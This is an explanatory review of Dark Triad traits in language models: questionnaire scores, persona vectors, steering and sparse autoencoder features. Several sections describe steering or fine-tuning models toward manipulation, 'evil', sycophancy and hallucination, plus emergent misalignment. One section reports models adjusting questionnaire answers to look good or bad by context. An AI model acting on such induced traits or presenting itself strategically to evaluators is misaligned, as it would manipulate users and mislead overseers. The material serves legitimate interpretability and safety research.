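# Dark Triad trait directions in language models and their link to harmful behavior

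## What are the Dark Triad traits, and what is a trait direction in a model?

The Dark Triad consists of three personality traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsive antisocial conduct). Psychologists study them together because people who score high on any one tend to exploit others and care little about the harm they cause. Everyone has each trait to some degree, as with extraversion, and a high score is not a diagnosis of a personality disorder.

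Researchers have also looked for these traits in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some give the model a personality questionnaire. Others search the numbers the model computes while processing text for a pattern associated with a trait, then strengthen that pattern to see whether the model begins to manipulate, lie or help with harmful requests. Both approaches take their definitions of the traits from research on people, where the traits are less clear-cut than their three names suggest.

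### Three traits or one?

*The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) gave the name "Dark Triad" to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which had separate research histories. The psychologist Richard Christie began the research on Machiavellianism by making a questionnaire from statements in Machiavelli's books. People who agreed with the statements behaved more coldly and manipulatively in laboratory studies. For narcissism, Raskin and Hall looked for milder, everyday forms of the grandiosity, entitlement, dominance and superiority seen in the clinical disorder. Psychopathy combines impulsivity and thrill-seeking with low empathy and low anxiety. Researchers built its questionnaire from items that separated diagnosed psychopaths from other people.

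The Dark Triad traits overlap but appear to be distinct, although by 2002 some psychologists suspected that they were the same trait. Paulhus and Williams gave 245 psychology students a questionnaire for each trait and found correlations between .25 and .50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation, between psychopathy and narcissism, rose only to .61 after correcting for noise in the questionnaires. The traits also differed in what they correlated with. Psychopathy was associated with low anxiety. Narcissistic students overrated their own intelligence and were slightly more likely to claim familiarity with made-up people and things that the researchers had included in a list of 90, while Machiavellian students did neither.

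These differences matter for predicting harm. *Dark Personalities*, the Paulhus Lab's summary of its later work, describes a laboratory study in which narcissists became aggressive after insults to their ego and psychopaths after physical threats. Neither provoked Machiavellians. Paulhus and Williams found in follow-up research that psychopathy predicted a wide range of antisocial behavior and that the other two traits did not. So even in people, a high score on a sinister-sounding trait may be a weak predictor of harmful behavior.

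Personality psychologists often describe people on five broad dimensions, the Big Five. In the 2002 study, low agreeableness was the only Big Five characteristic that all three traits shared. A rival scheme, HEXACO, adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, which is the tendency to deal fairly with others even when one could exploit them and get away with it. All three traits are also associated with low honesty-humility.

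Another answer is the dark core, also called the Dark Factor of Personality. It is the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others, together with beliefs that excuse doing so (for example, that people who get mistreated usually brought it on themselves). The dark core resembles general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. It is the equivalent general factor behind Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spite and other dark traits.

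In *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) used four studies with more than 2,500 people to test whether the dark core is anything more than low honesty-humility. The two measures overlapped heavily, sharing about 66% of their variance. But the dark core better predicted people's scores on a range of dark traits almost four years later, and it captured distrustful beliefs and lack of empathy that low honesty-humility missed. It also covers spite, such as paying a small sum to see a disliked classmate fail an exam. Greed does not explain that choice, since the spiteful person ends up poorer. Three of the four researchers had proposed the dark core, so they had a stake in the answer, though the difference in content is clear from the questionnaire items.

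The older dispute over whether the three traits are distinct enough to treat separately is still open. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), found substantial correlations among them and cast doubt on whether they are distinct. The same doubt applies to language models. If a model has something like a dark core and little else, searches for "Machiavellianism" and "psychopathy" inside it will find nearly the same pattern, and using separate names won't improve predictions of what the model does.

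### Knowing what others feel without feeling it

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks or feels, while affective empathy is sharing the feeling, or at least being moved by it. The Dark Triad is usually pictured as strong cognitive empathy with little affective empathy, a combination that would help a con artist. Wai and Tiliopoulos (2012), in *The affective and cognitive empathic nature of the dark triad of personality*, tested 139 university students with questionnaires and facial expression tasks. All three traits were associated with weaker affective empathy, but there was little sign of weaker cognitive empathy.

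Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, treat this split as a defining feature of the Dark Triad. If an altered model becomes callous but still reads emotions well, they count that as a similarity to dark personalities in humans. This comparison depends on how well the split identifies the Dark Triad in people. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants. Their average correlations are shown below, next to the correlations with agreeableness from Paulhus and Williams.

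| Trait | Agreeableness | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.47 | −.29 | −.09 |
| Narcissism | −.36 | −.13 | .06 (not significant) |
| Psychopathy | −.25 | −.35 | −.23 |

The split between intact cognitive empathy and reduced affective empathy holds up fairly well for Machiavellianism. It is weak for narcissism, because the loss of affective empathy is small. In psychopathy, cognitive empathy is lower too, even though people most associate this trait with the cold, perceptive manipulator. Studies disagree widely on how much lower, and Shukla and Upadhyay's prediction interval for a future study of psychopathy and cognitive empathy runs from strongly negative to mildly positive. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, a separate literature review, reports a negative correlation for psychopathy in about 90% of the results it covers. Most of this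 evidence is self-reported, and people's ratings of their own empathy reflect their willingness to empathize as well as their ability. Still, a model with reduced cognitive and affective empathy would resemble human psychopathy about as closely as one with only reduced affective empathy.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, measure empathy with a 36-item questionnaire that splits affective empathy into two parts. Affective resonance is concern and compassion. Affective dissonance is an inappropriate emotional response, such as pleasure at someone's pain. An earlier network analysis that they cite found that affective dissonance was the strongest link among the three dark traits.

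### The questionnaires

Research on language models repeatedly uses four questionnaires. Of these, only the Short Dark Triad (SD3) covers all three traits. Respondents rate 27 statements, nine for each trait, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One Machiavellianism statement is that people should keep track of information that could hurt others later. A narcissism statement is that the respondent is special because everyone keeps saying so, and a psychopathy statement is that revenge should be fast and ugly. Five statements are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the score.

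PsyToolkit's *Short dark triad*, a page for researchers who want to run the test, lists average human scores of 3.1 for Machiavellianism, 2.8 for narcissism and 2.4 for psychopathy. The page puts the upper limit of the "normal range" only one standard deviation above each average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores above that limit, so a model that does so is not necessarily malicious. A model could also score high on the narcissism part by boasting, because, according to Horsten and colleagues, that part mostly captures grandiosity and a taste for authority and leaves out the aggressive, exploitative kind of narcissism closest to the dark core.

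The other three questionnaires are older, and each measures one trait:

- The MACH-IV, for Machiavellianism, has 20 statements. One of them, in the list in McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment 10.6*, is that the way to handle people is to give them the answer they would like.
- The Narcissistic Personality Inventory has 40 pairs of statements, and the respondent picks one from each pair. In a version for adolescents that Shukla and Upadhyay describe, one pair sets fear at the thought of ruling the world against confidence that the world would be better for it.
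- The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale exists in several versions. The one in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Self report psychopathy srp iii* has 64 statements in four groups: interpersonal manipulation, callous affect, erratic lifestyle and antisocial behavior. A statement in the Spanish version, which Gomez Leal (2019), in *Spanish Adaptation of Self-Report Psychopathy Scale*, reproduces, is about having no fear of treading on others to get one's way.

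All four depend on what the respondent chooses to admit, which is a good reason to examine the computation that produces the answers. Whether a language model's answers are consistent enough to count as a score is a separate problem.

### From a trait to a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list, written h, is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A trait direction is an arrow in that space that points from activations without the trait toward activations with it.

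The commonest way to find the arrow is to subtract one average from another. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), from the company that makes Claude, describes an automated version. The researchers supply the name of a trait and a description in plain language. Their software writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviors, collects the model's replies, and compares the activations behind replies that show the trait with the activations behind replies that do not:

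v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

The result, v, is what Anthropic calls a persona vector.

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation. Two manipulative replies give the activations (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3), which average to (3, 2, 3). Two honest replies give (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), which average to (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the manipulative average gives v = (2, 1, 2).

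To read the trait in a new piece of text, researchers project its activation onto v. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, an operation written h·v. Take a new activation h = (1, 2, 1). Its projection is 1×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 6. That number means nothing without a reference point, but the two averages supply one: the manipulative average projects to 14 and the honest average to 5. A reading of 6 is close to the honest end. (Researchers often divide by the length of v, here 3, so that readings from different directions are comparable.)

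Steering uses the same arrow to push. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of v to the activation and let the remaining layers carry on from there, with the model's weights (its permanent, learned settings) unchanged:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the activation is pushed toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away. With α = 0.5, the activation (1, 2, 1) becomes (2, 2.5, 2) and its projection rises from 6 to 10.5, past the halfway mark of 9.5. With α = 1, it becomes (3, 3, 3) and its projection is 15, above the average for manipulative replies. It is also easy to push a real model too far, which can produce gibberish. When Berg and Lulla amplified five dark components at once in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, the model failed on 75% of the items in one of their tests.

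An inherent weakness of subtraction is that v captures every difference between the two sets of replies, including differences unrelated to the trait. Suppose the manipulative replies came from a prompt that told the model to play a villain, and the third number in the toy activations tracks play-acting of any kind. A harmless pirate story with activation (1, 1, 4) would then project to 2 + 1 + 8 = 11, well on the manipulative side, even though nobody in the story manipulates anyone.

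The overlap among the human traits also makes similarity between their directions hard to interpret. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the toy model's direction for psychopathy were (2, 2, 1), its cosine with (2, 1, 2) would be 8/9. Directions that close could equally reflect a common dark core or a common villain prompt, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from the cosine alone.

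### Sparse autoencoder features

The second method starts from the activations and leaves the trait for later. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few building blocks from a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the amount of it present in a given text. "Sparse" means that almost all the amounts are zero for any given text. The directions are called SAE features, and the hope is that each corresponds to something a person can recognize. In the toy model, the direction (2, 1, 2) might split into twice the feature (1, 0, 1) plus the feature (0, 1, 0). The first feature might be active on threats and the second on flattery, whereas a trait direction combines them.

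Features in real models usually have short labels, such as "Manipulation and control" for feature 10428, which Berg and Lulla use. Another language model typically writes the label after looking at texts that activate the feature, so the label is a guess about the feature's content and may not describe what amplifying the feature does. For this reason, Berg and Lulla warn that choosing features by label risks circularity. They instead compare dark and prosocial replies, much as in the subtraction method, and keep the features whose activity differs most. Steering then works as before, with a feature's direction in place of v.

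Training can also shift a model toward a trait, without anyone adding a vector. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow data. Anthropic gives the example that training a model to write insecure code can make it "evil" in many contexts unrelated to code.

### Encoding, predicting, causing

When researchers say they have found a trait in a model, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

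The weakest claim is that a direction encodes the trait, meaning that activations from text that shows the trait project higher onto it than activations from text that does not. A fair test uses new text, since v will nearly always separate the examples used to compute it. Even passing this test may be weak evidence of how the model itself behaves. A model has to represent manipulation to summarize *Othello*, so it could have a direction that detects manipulation in Iago's speeches without ever manipulating anyone itself.

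A stronger claim is that the direction predicts behavior, which requires measuring the projection before the behavior occurs. Anthropic tested this with a direction for "evil", using instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait to varying degrees, and found that the projection rose before the model gave an evil reply. This was a fairly easy prediction, because the instructions differed in how much evil they called for and the projection may partly have reflected the instruction. A harder test would hold the instructions fixed and use the projection to predict in which of many ordinary conversations the model will behave badly.

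To show that the direction causes behavior, researchers have to intervene on it. When Anthropic added the same vector to the activations, the models began to talk about unethical acts, which is good evidence that the vector can change what a model writes. To show that the effect is specific to the trait, researchers also need to compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. They need tests in which the model makes a choice as well as describing itself. Even then, adding a vector doesn't show whether the model uses that direction without the added vector. To show that a model's own lies depend on a direction, researchers have to remove it and check whether the lying stops while the model's other abilities survive. A vector can change behavior when added and still fail this test if it produces reckless text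 through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

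## What do Dark Triad questionnaire scores show about a model?

Researchers who strengthen a dark trait inside a model, or train a model to have one, often check the result with a questionnaire, usually the SD3. Lulla and colleagues did this with their fine-tuned models. A higher score counts as evidence that the model has more of the trait. The strength of that evidence depends on what the questionnaire measures in unaltered models, and published scores for nominally the same model differ by as much as a full point on the five-point scale.

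### Scores of unmodified models

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) reported the first results in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*. They gave the SD3 to OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and added GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B in a later version of the study. All five models scored above the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and all but GPT-4 did so on psychopathy. They concluded that dark personality patterns are common in language models, including those trained to avoid toxic language.

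GPT-3's psychopathy score is probably the least informative of these scores, although it looks the worst. It was 2.93, which is 0.84 above the human average, but GPT-3 also scored close to 3 on the other two Dark Triad traits and between 2.93 and 3.30 on every Big Five trait in the same study. A program that picked answers at random from a five-point scale would average 3 on every trait. Most people disagree with psychopathy questionnaire statements such as that revenge should be fast and ugly, so an average of 3 looks psychopathic even if the answers are random.

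Later results were mostly milder. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and added six newer models in June 2024. The table shows the scores from both studies, with the human averages used in each.

| Study | Model | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |
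| | GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| | InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| | GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| | Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| Bodroža and colleagues | Human average | 3.15 | 2.82 | 2.18 |
| | GPT-3 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 3.34 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| | GPT-4 | 2.17 | 2.61 | 1.84 |
| | GPT-4o | 2.28 | 2.72 | 1.89 |
| | Gemini | 2.44 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
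| | Llama 3 | 2.45 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| | Mixtral | 3.89 | 2.56 | 2.17 |

Models usually score lowest on psychopathy, but so do people. The newer models fall further below people on Machiavellianism. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 all scored more than one standard deviation below the human average on that trait, while none scored that far below it on psychopathy. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) also found that GPT-4 scored far below people on Machiavellianism and narcissism but only slightly below them on psychopathy.

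GPT-4 scored 3.19 on Machiavellianism in one of the two studies and 2.17 in the other. The studies may have tested different versions of the model, and they used different prompts. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a test, while Bodroža and colleagues told their models to pretend to be human. Mistral's model Mixtral had the highest Machiavellianism score in the table, but *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that Mixtral and GPT-4 had the lowest average scores on dark traits of the models it tested.

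### Asking the same model again

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, measured how much of this variation comes from how researchers ask the questions. They gave the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire to openly available models of many sizes, put the questions in 250 different orders, and reworded each question 100 ways. In these tests they turned off randomness in the models' word choice, so an answer could change only if the text before it changed.

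Reordering alone changed the scores. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's size), answers to a single question varied with a standard deviation above 0.3. If the errors were independent, averaging nine questions would reduce this to about 0.1, which is small beside the differences in the table. But they may well not be independent, because the models could see their earlier answers, and one early answer could shift many later ones in the same direction.

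Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. Reordering the questions changed the large models' answers less than rewording them did. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation. Answers were about as unstable after the researchers rewrote items that make little sense for a chatbot. For example, they replaced a statement about being willing to say whatever gets results with one about truth mattering less than the goal.

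Bodroža and colleagues repeated their test after five days. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4's two sets of psychopathy answers agreed at .90, but its narcissism answers agreed at only .36. Mixtral's figure for narcissism was −.08. Llama 3's answers were fairly stable on all three traits, so a single reliability figure for all language models would be misleading.

The language of the questionnaire can matter even more. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma, 2024) gave GPT-3 a ten-item Big Five test and got usable answers in nine languages. Its agreeableness averaged 6.1 out of 7 in English and 3.2 in Spanish. Since low agreeableness goes with all three dark traits in people, GPT-3 would look considerably darker when tested in Spanish than in English.

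Tosato and colleagues did find a consistent pattern in the scores, with larger models scoring lower on all three dark traits, sometimes below the usual human range. They suspect this partly explains why larger models give steadier answers, since answers near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary.

### Scenarios instead of self-descriptions

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that asks models to choose responses to everyday dilemmas instead of describing themselves. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand the 71 statements in the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire into 1,600 descriptions of behavior, and then into 8,000 scenarios using a database of common social situations. Each scenario has four possible responses, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it. A model's score for a trait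 is the share of its choices that are high-trait responses.

TRAIT has fewer practical problems than SD3. On average, eight models refused 46% of SD3 items when they answered freely and 28% when they chose from a list. For TRAIT's Dark Triad items, they refused 3% and 0%. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 67% of SD3 answers but only 28% of TRAIT answers. Some of that difference may come from TRAIT's coarser scoring, since SD3's five-point scale gives an answer more ways to change. Two psychology professionals who reviewed a sample of 200 TRAIT items correctly distinguished the high-trait options from the low-trait ones 97.5% of the time.

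That last result also reveals a weakness, because if a psychologist can spot the Machiavellian option almost every time, a model probably can too. It may then avoid that option for the same reason it would disagree with an SD3 statement. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, so they reflect how it portrays narcissists and psychopaths. Choosing from four written responses is also quite different from manipulating a real user.

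### Faking good and faking bad

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, September 2026) used TRAIT to test whether models adjust their answers to the situation, as human job applicants do. The seven models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each answered about 1,000 items per trait under five introductions. The baseline introduction promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

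Two introductions gave the model a reason to look good. In one, it was applying for a job at a psychological treatment center, and in the other, a court was assessing whether it was ready to return to society. The other two introductions gave it a reason to look bad. In one, it was applying to lead a corporate restructuring that would hurt employees, and in the other, a court was deciding between harsh custody and clinical treatment after a serious incident. None of the introductions included instructions on how to answer.

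At baseline, the models chose Machiavellian options most often, narcissistic ones less often, and psychopathic ones almost never, with a few exceptions. Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in the two settings where they had a reason to look good, especially the job application. All seven lowered their psychopathy scores in the job application, though several of those scores were already very low. Mistral Large 3 started with a relatively high psychopathy score and lowered it substantially in both settings. The restructuring job raised most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. The court case had mixed effects, and psychopathy scores sometimes fell when the researchers expected them to rise.

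Explicit instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the models to project a ruthless strategic profile for the restructuring job, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. Psychopathy scores also rose sharply in several models, although Lee and colleagues had found in 2024 that prompts could not bring out high psychopathy. Under explicit instructions, between 37% and 61% of GPT-4.1's answers were missing or filtered, mainly in the court case, but the answers it did give shifted as strongly as any other model's.

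Scores rose less in the court case, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the explicit court prompt asked the model to simulate severe psychological impairment, which is quite different from being manipulative or grandiose.

When people fake a questionnaire, they depart from their honest answers, but it is harder to say what a model's honest answers would be. A promise of privacy is another prompt, and there is no particular reason to treat the answers that follow it as the true ones. Popa and colleagues likewise interpret the shifts as sensitivity to context rather than deliberate deception. A chatbot's low Dark Triad score may therefore mainly reflect training to give socially desirable answers, which it could do whether or not it would manipulate someone in another setting.

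### Does the scale measure the same thing?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name says it measures. There is evidence that the SD3 does this for people, since answers to statements about the same trait tend to correlate, and the scores are related to other measures and to behavior. Researchers would have to establish this again for models. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which gave clinical questionnaires to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, makes the same point about diagnostic cut-offs, which show where a model's answers fall on a human scale but do not establish that the model has the condition.

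There is reason to doubt that the evidence carries over to models. Popa and colleagues describe earlier work by Sühr and colleagues in which models often agreed both that they were extroverted and that they were introverted. A habit of agreeing would badly distort SD3 scores, because agreement raises the score on 22 of the 27 statements and lowers it on the other five. A model that answered 4 ("agree") to everything would average (22 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 27, or about 3.6. That is well above the human averages, even though the model would also have agreed with the five statements that contradict the rest.

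It is also unclear whom the answers describe. When Bodroža and colleagues asked models to pretend to be human, the models may have answered for an imagined person. Without such a prompt, many SD3 statements have no clear meaning for a chatbot, which, for example, has no enemies to take revenge on.

### Do the scores predict conduct?

A score could be useful without measuring a human trait if it predicted what a model does. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which models' self-reports correlated with their behavior. The largest direct tests from 2025 and 2026 give less support for such a link, at least for broad personality traits. Those tests did not use Dark Triad scales, so they apply to the SD3 only by analogy.

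*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to Big Five and self-control questionnaires with their behavior in tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between answers and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The large Qwen3 model had the highest share in the predicted direction, at 82%.

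*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched measures of self-report and behavior. It turned questionnaire statements into realistic requests for advice and tested 25 models on requests where people disagreed, so that models couldn't just give the accepted answer. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two measures use different scales, so both results could be accurate. Stronger evidence against the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict whether a model would be more or less impulsive than other models. Impulsiveness is part of psychopathy, so this is the closest of these results to the Dark Triad.

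Big Five traits predict specific actions weakly even in people, with correlations rarely above .20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about the specific behavior each task would test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at .40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as strongly as in people, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing.

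Much of that success depended on the model's questionnaire answers being in the same conversation as the task. When the两 were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. For honesty it fell only from .67 to .53, but "honesty" here meant confidence that matched accuracy, not avoiding deception. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. On a test of implicit bias, a stronger self-reported intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers in both settings.

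Studies of trait directions usually compare a model with itself before and after an intervention, so they don't have to rely on human norms. But an intervention can change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its behavior. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy did not measurably change. Steering or fine-tuning could raise SD3 scores in the same way, so researchers also need to measure behavior in a conversation where the model cannot see its questionnaire answers.

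## How are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy located in activations?

To find a trait direction, researchers need a set of texts that show the trait and a set that do not. The direction captures whatever differs between the two sets, so the choice of text matters at least as much as the calculation. Researchers can instruct a model to have a trait and then to lack it, give it statements that someone with the trait would or would not agree with, or search for sparse autoencoder features that are active in only one set of texts. Most of this work covers the Big Five or a general "evil" trait, and much less studies the three dark traits separately.

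### Instructing the model to have the trait

Anthropic's persona-vector pipeline starts with a description of a trait. For Machiavellianism, the description might be that the model manipulates people strategically for its own benefit. The pipeline turns the description into opposing prompts, collects the model's replies to them, and computes a vector from the difference in activations between the two sets of replies. The researchers then check the vector by steering the model with it and seeing whether its replies shift toward the trait.

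Anthropic ran the pipeline on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also covered politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. None of these is a Dark Triad trait, though the method should work for any trait someone can define.

The steering check gave a different result for each of the three main vectors. The sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. This is decent evidence that the vectors don't all just push the models toward bad behavior in general. The check would be harder for Dark Triad vectors to pass because the traits overlap so much. A narcissism vector would have to produce boasting and entitlement without producing the callousness of psychopathy.

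Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Your Model a Low-Empathy or Warmth Person*, also used opposite instructions, for seven characteristics such as assertiveness, competence and trust. They placed each instruction before questions from TRAIT, Lee and colleagues' scenario test, and recorded the activation at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt. To get one direction per characteristic, they then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The model has not yet written anything when the activation is recorded, so the activation reflects the instruction and the question more than the model's behavior.

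One of the instruction pairs shows how easily this method can go wrong. For "achievement striving", the positive instruction describes someone who strives for success while looking after relationships, and the negative one describes someone who chases success constantly and ends up isolated. Both people strive for achievement, so the direction between them probably captures balance or happiness more than striving. A pair of prompts for psychopathy could fail in the same way if, for example, only the psychopathic character were unhappy.

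### Trait statements

Perez and colleagues (2022) had a language model write large sets of first-person statements for many personas, including one set for each Dark Triad trait. According to *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025), the prompts asked for statements that the persona would agree with and other people would not, and a model then labeled each statement as matching the persona or not, with a confidence score. A statement labeled as not matching narcissism isn't necessarily modest, because the label only means that narcissism is absent. Subtracting the activations for non-matching statements from those for matching ones therefore gives a direction from a mixture of non-narcissistic statements toward narcissism.

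Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted this method. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for short statements that a person who "is Machiavellian" would or would not identify with, and did the same for narcissism, psychopathy and many other traits. From 35,000 attempts on each side, they kept 500 that were fluent and not too similar to one another. They then used a separate text model to convert these statements and those from Perez and colleagues to vectors. The average Machiavellian and narcissistic statements had a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with their counterparts, and the average psychopathic statement about 0.93. This shows that two language models produce similar descriptions of a psychopath. It doesn't show whether psychologists would agree with those descriptions, because the only definition the generator received was the adjective.

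Blas and colleagues then presented the statements to 14 models in two formats. In the yes-or-no format, the prompt asked whether a statement described the model accurately, and they filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer. In the statement format, the prompt was "Tell me about yourself" and they filled in the statement itself as the answer. They averaged the activations over each text at every layer.

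A simple classifier trained on activations from the yes-or-no format could tell trait from non-trait on statements it had not seen with 100% accuracy, at every layer of every model and for every trait tested, including the dark ones. With the statement format, classifiers were perfect in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues attribute the difference to the words "Yes" and "No", which are easy to tell apart whatever the question, so the perfect score is not evidence that the models represent narcissism.

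In steering tests on the Big Five, a vector from the statement format had the strongest effect on open-ended answers in 89.5% of comparisons, against 1.2% for the equivalent vector from the yes-or-no format. These figures somewhat overstate the statement format's advantage, because the classifier that scored the answers was trained on the same statements that produced the vectors. But when GPT-5.1 scored the answers, the statement vectors still beat a strong prompting method in 11 of the 14 models.

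The vector that worked best is half the difference between the two groups' averages. Adding it once moves an activation from the midpoint between the groups to the average of the trait group, so α, the steering strength, has the same meaning at every layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest effects on conscientiousness came at α = 9. That moves an activation about nine times the distance from the midpoint to the average conscientious statement, which is probably well outside the range that ordinary text produces, even when the steered output is fluent.

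The results for the dark traits are mostly qualitative. Blas and colleagues wrote scenarios based on a questionnaire that adds sadism to the Dark Triad. They report that steered answers were fluent and expressed the intended traits, though they sometimes had to adjust α by hand. They did not publish SD3 scores for steered models, but they tested how well a classifier could recognize each trait from the wording of the statements alone. It was right for 97.5% of narcissism statements, 96.5% of Machiavellianism statements and 90.5% of psychopathy statements, the lowest of the 13 traits. Psychopathy may be less uniform, since it covers both coldness and recklessness.

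Psychopathy may be harder to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering usually worked well for safety-relevant behaviors, and often better than prompting for hallucination and sycophancy. The "psychopathic" trait was an exception in Llama, where steering made the model worse at expressing it.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Berg and Lulla took 140 items from established questionnaires, including the MACH-IV, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory and the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. They gave each item to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct twice, once with an instruction to respond with manipulation, entitlement and exploitation, and once with an instruction to respond with honesty, cooperation and empathy. They then looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between the two sets of replies. The top three were labeled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for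 societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences". A keyword search of the feature labels produced three other features.

In their first attempt, the model answered only that it strongly agreed or disagreed, and no features clearly separated the two personas. The method began to work once the replies were two or three sentences long. Blas and colleagues found something similar with "Yes" and "No" answers. A one-word answer shows very little of the trait. It separates the groups perfectly if every dark example has the same answer, but probably not at all if the dark persona agrees with some items and disagrees with others.

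To check that the features were stable, Berg and Lulla repeated the search with replies to 15 interpersonal scenarios they had written by hand. "Manipulation and control" ranked first again, and two of the top five features matched exactly. This is good support for the "manipulation and control" feature and modest support for the rest. Both searches compared a dark character with a kind one, so the repeat cannot rule out that the features represent playing a villain. The dark prompt also combined all three traits, so the search could find a general dark persona but not a separate direction for each trait.

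Yang and colleagues took a more indirect approach. They looked for SAE features linked to a person's background, such as wealth, education, ideology and family relations, and measured how amplifying them changed TRAIT scores. To find these features, they had GPT-4o write descriptions of contrasting kinds of people, such as rich and poor, and kept features that were active on only one kind. They used layer 31 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google and layer 12 of a 2-billion-parameter one.

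The large model hardly moved. It began with scores of 4.3% for Machiavellianism, 4.3% for narcissism and 5.7% for psychopathy, and no background feature changed any of them by more than about three points. The small model changed enormously, as these scores show:

| Amplified feature (Gemma-2B) | Agreeableness | Openness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 77.5 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 42.4 |
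| Relaxed family relations | 25.8 | 25.5 | 66.2 | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| Strained family relations | 60.6 | 70.2 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 59.3 |
| Communism | 36.3 | 31.4 | 65.7 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Conservatism | 39.5 | 33.4 | 62.6 | 51.5 | 39.0 |

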